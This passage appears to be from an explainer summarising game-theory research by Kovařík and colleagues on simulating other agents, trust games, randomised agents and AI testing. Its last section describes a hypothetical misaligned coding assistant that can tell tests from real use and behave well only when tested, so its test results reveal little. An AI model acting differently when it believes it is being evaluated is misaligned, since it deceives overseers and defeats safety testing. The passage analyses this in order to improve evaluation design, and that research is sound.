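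The earlier formula for honesty explains why Alice simulates exactly this often. Her trust is worth $150,000 to a dishonest Bobble and $25,000 to an honest one, so honesty costs $125,000 and c/b is 5/6. Honesty therefore pays if d/h is below 1/6. Alice always trusts an assistant that cooperates, and she trusts one that defects only when she doesn't simulate it, which happens 1/6 of the time, so d/h is exactly 1/6. She simulates just often enough to make honesty and dishonesty pay equally well.

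Cheaper simulation makes Bobble more honest, but Alice simulates just as often, because how often she does so depends only on Bobble's payoffs. If simulation costs $1,000, Bobble defects only 1% of the time. Above $20,000, the cooperative equilibrium disappears and Alice walks away. At every positive cost, there is also an equilibrium in which Bobble usually defects and Alice walks away without simulating, so the option to simulate makes trust possible but doesn't guarantee it.

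Kovařík and colleagues prove a more general result for games in which a binding commitment by the simulated player would make both players better off than any equilibrium of the original game. Except in some cases with ties, if simulating reduces the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount, allowing simulation adds an equilibrium that is better for both players than any in the original game.

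Simulation can also harm both players. In another of their examples, two people can start a business together and earn 100 each. One of them then puts her profit in an account with a four-letter password, which her partner doesn't need to know to trust her. He doesn't try to guess it, because there are 456,976 possibilities and a wrong guess would send him to prison. If he could easily simulate her choice of password, he would steal the money. She would foresee this and refuse to start the business, so neither would earn the 100.

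The simulator can lose even if simulation is free and optional. In the game below, the row player can simulate the column player. The row player's payoff is listed first.

| | Column plays left | Column plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Row plays down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the column player plays left, which gives her more whatever the row player does. He responds with down and gets 2. If she expects him to simulate her, she can play right, knowing that he will see this and respond with up. She then gets 2 and he gets only 1. As in ASP, the ability to learn the other player's move leaves him worse off.

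In still other games, an intermediate simulation cost is best. Suppose two players can each refuse to join a venture that would be unfair to the first if he never simulated the second, and unfair to the second if the first always did. Both can gain only if the cost of simulation is above zero but not too high. Kovařík and colleagues also show that determining whether simulation helps can be computationally hard in an arbitrary game, but is easy in typical games without ties if the cost is low.

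### When the predictor learns only the odds

An imitation of an honest policy can keep most of its promises. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that use random numbers the simulator can't predict. The simulator learns the probability of each action, but not which action the agent will take.

They use a similar trust game, in which Alice decides whether to trust Bob's robot with her money. If the robot cooperates, she and Bob gain $20,000 each. If it defects, she loses $100,000 and Bob gains $100,000. If Bob plans to send a robot that always cooperates, he could do better with one that cooperates 99% of the time, since Alice would still trust it. By the same reasoning, he can keep lowering the cooperation rate to 100/120, or about 83.3%, where Alice no longer gains anything on average by trusting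 the robot. She then can't recover the cost of the simulation, so she doesn't simulate. Without simulation, Bob has no reason to send a robot that cooperates at all, so Alice refuses to trust it.

The paper proves a more general result for agents that see the other player's move before they act. If the other player learns only the odds of the agent's actions, and the agent doesn't respond in a way that is needlessly bad for both, this never creates an equilibrium that is better for both players than every equilibrium of the original game. The hitchhiker is such an agent because it already knows that the driver has trusted it when it has to pay. Suppose the trip costs the driver $200. A hitchhiker that pays the $1,000 with a probability just above 20% gives her barely enough reason to stop. If judging the hitchhiker's sincerity cost her anything, she would do better not to stop.

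Alice can solve the problem if she can trust the robot partially and the robot can't distinguish this from full trust. Suppose partial trust earns Alice and Bob $10,000 each if the robot cooperates, but costs Alice $25,000 and earns Bob $25,000 if it defects. Full trust is then better for Alice than partial trust only if the robot cooperates more than about 88% of the time. Bob wants full trust, so he can't lower the robot's cooperation rate any further than that. At that rate, Alice still gains about $5,900 on average.

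This is enough to pay for simulation. If simulation costs $2,000, there is an equilibrium in which Bob sends the 88% robot 92% of the time and otherwise sends one that always defects. Alice simulates about 31% of the time and otherwise partially trusts the robot without looking. On average, she gains about $3,400 and he gains about $17,000. Bob can't keep all the gains from Alice's trust because she has the option of trusting him less.

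Learning only the odds of each choice can be an advantage when privacy matters. Someone who simulated a business partner and saw only those odds would learn that she picks her password at random, but not which password she will pick, so they could still do business.

### Judging an agent by its behaviour

If a program is too complicated to analyse, one can judge it by its behaviour in tests. In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) imagine a company that tests an AI coding assistant on 1,000 tasks and will then use it for 10,000 more. The company initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned, which here means that it would prefer to write insecure code. Suppose that a misaligned assistant would have a 1% chance of writing insecure code on each task, independently of the others. It would then pass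 every test with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, so after 1,000 successes the odds that the assistant is misaligned are less than 1 in 20,000.

The calculation is correct, but it assumes that the assistant is equally likely to write insecure code in every task, whether or not the task is a test. Kovařík and colleagues argue that a system that can reason strategically about its situation may violate this assumption. They recommend stating explicitly which situations the system can distinguish, then using game theory to work out what a test result would show. In their simplest model, the system can't tell whether it is in a test or in use, much like a person in front of Newcomb's boxes who might be a simulated copy. It therefore has to follow the same policy in both situations, so the test is informative about later use. If it can tell them apart, it can follow a different policy in each, and the test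 result may reveal little about its behaviour in use.

The driver in the desert has the same problem if she knows only how the hitchhiker has behaved when it had little to lose by keeping its promises. Kovařík and colleagues see testing as a complement to mathematical proofs and to reasoning about a system's design, neither of which relies on a sample of past behaviour.
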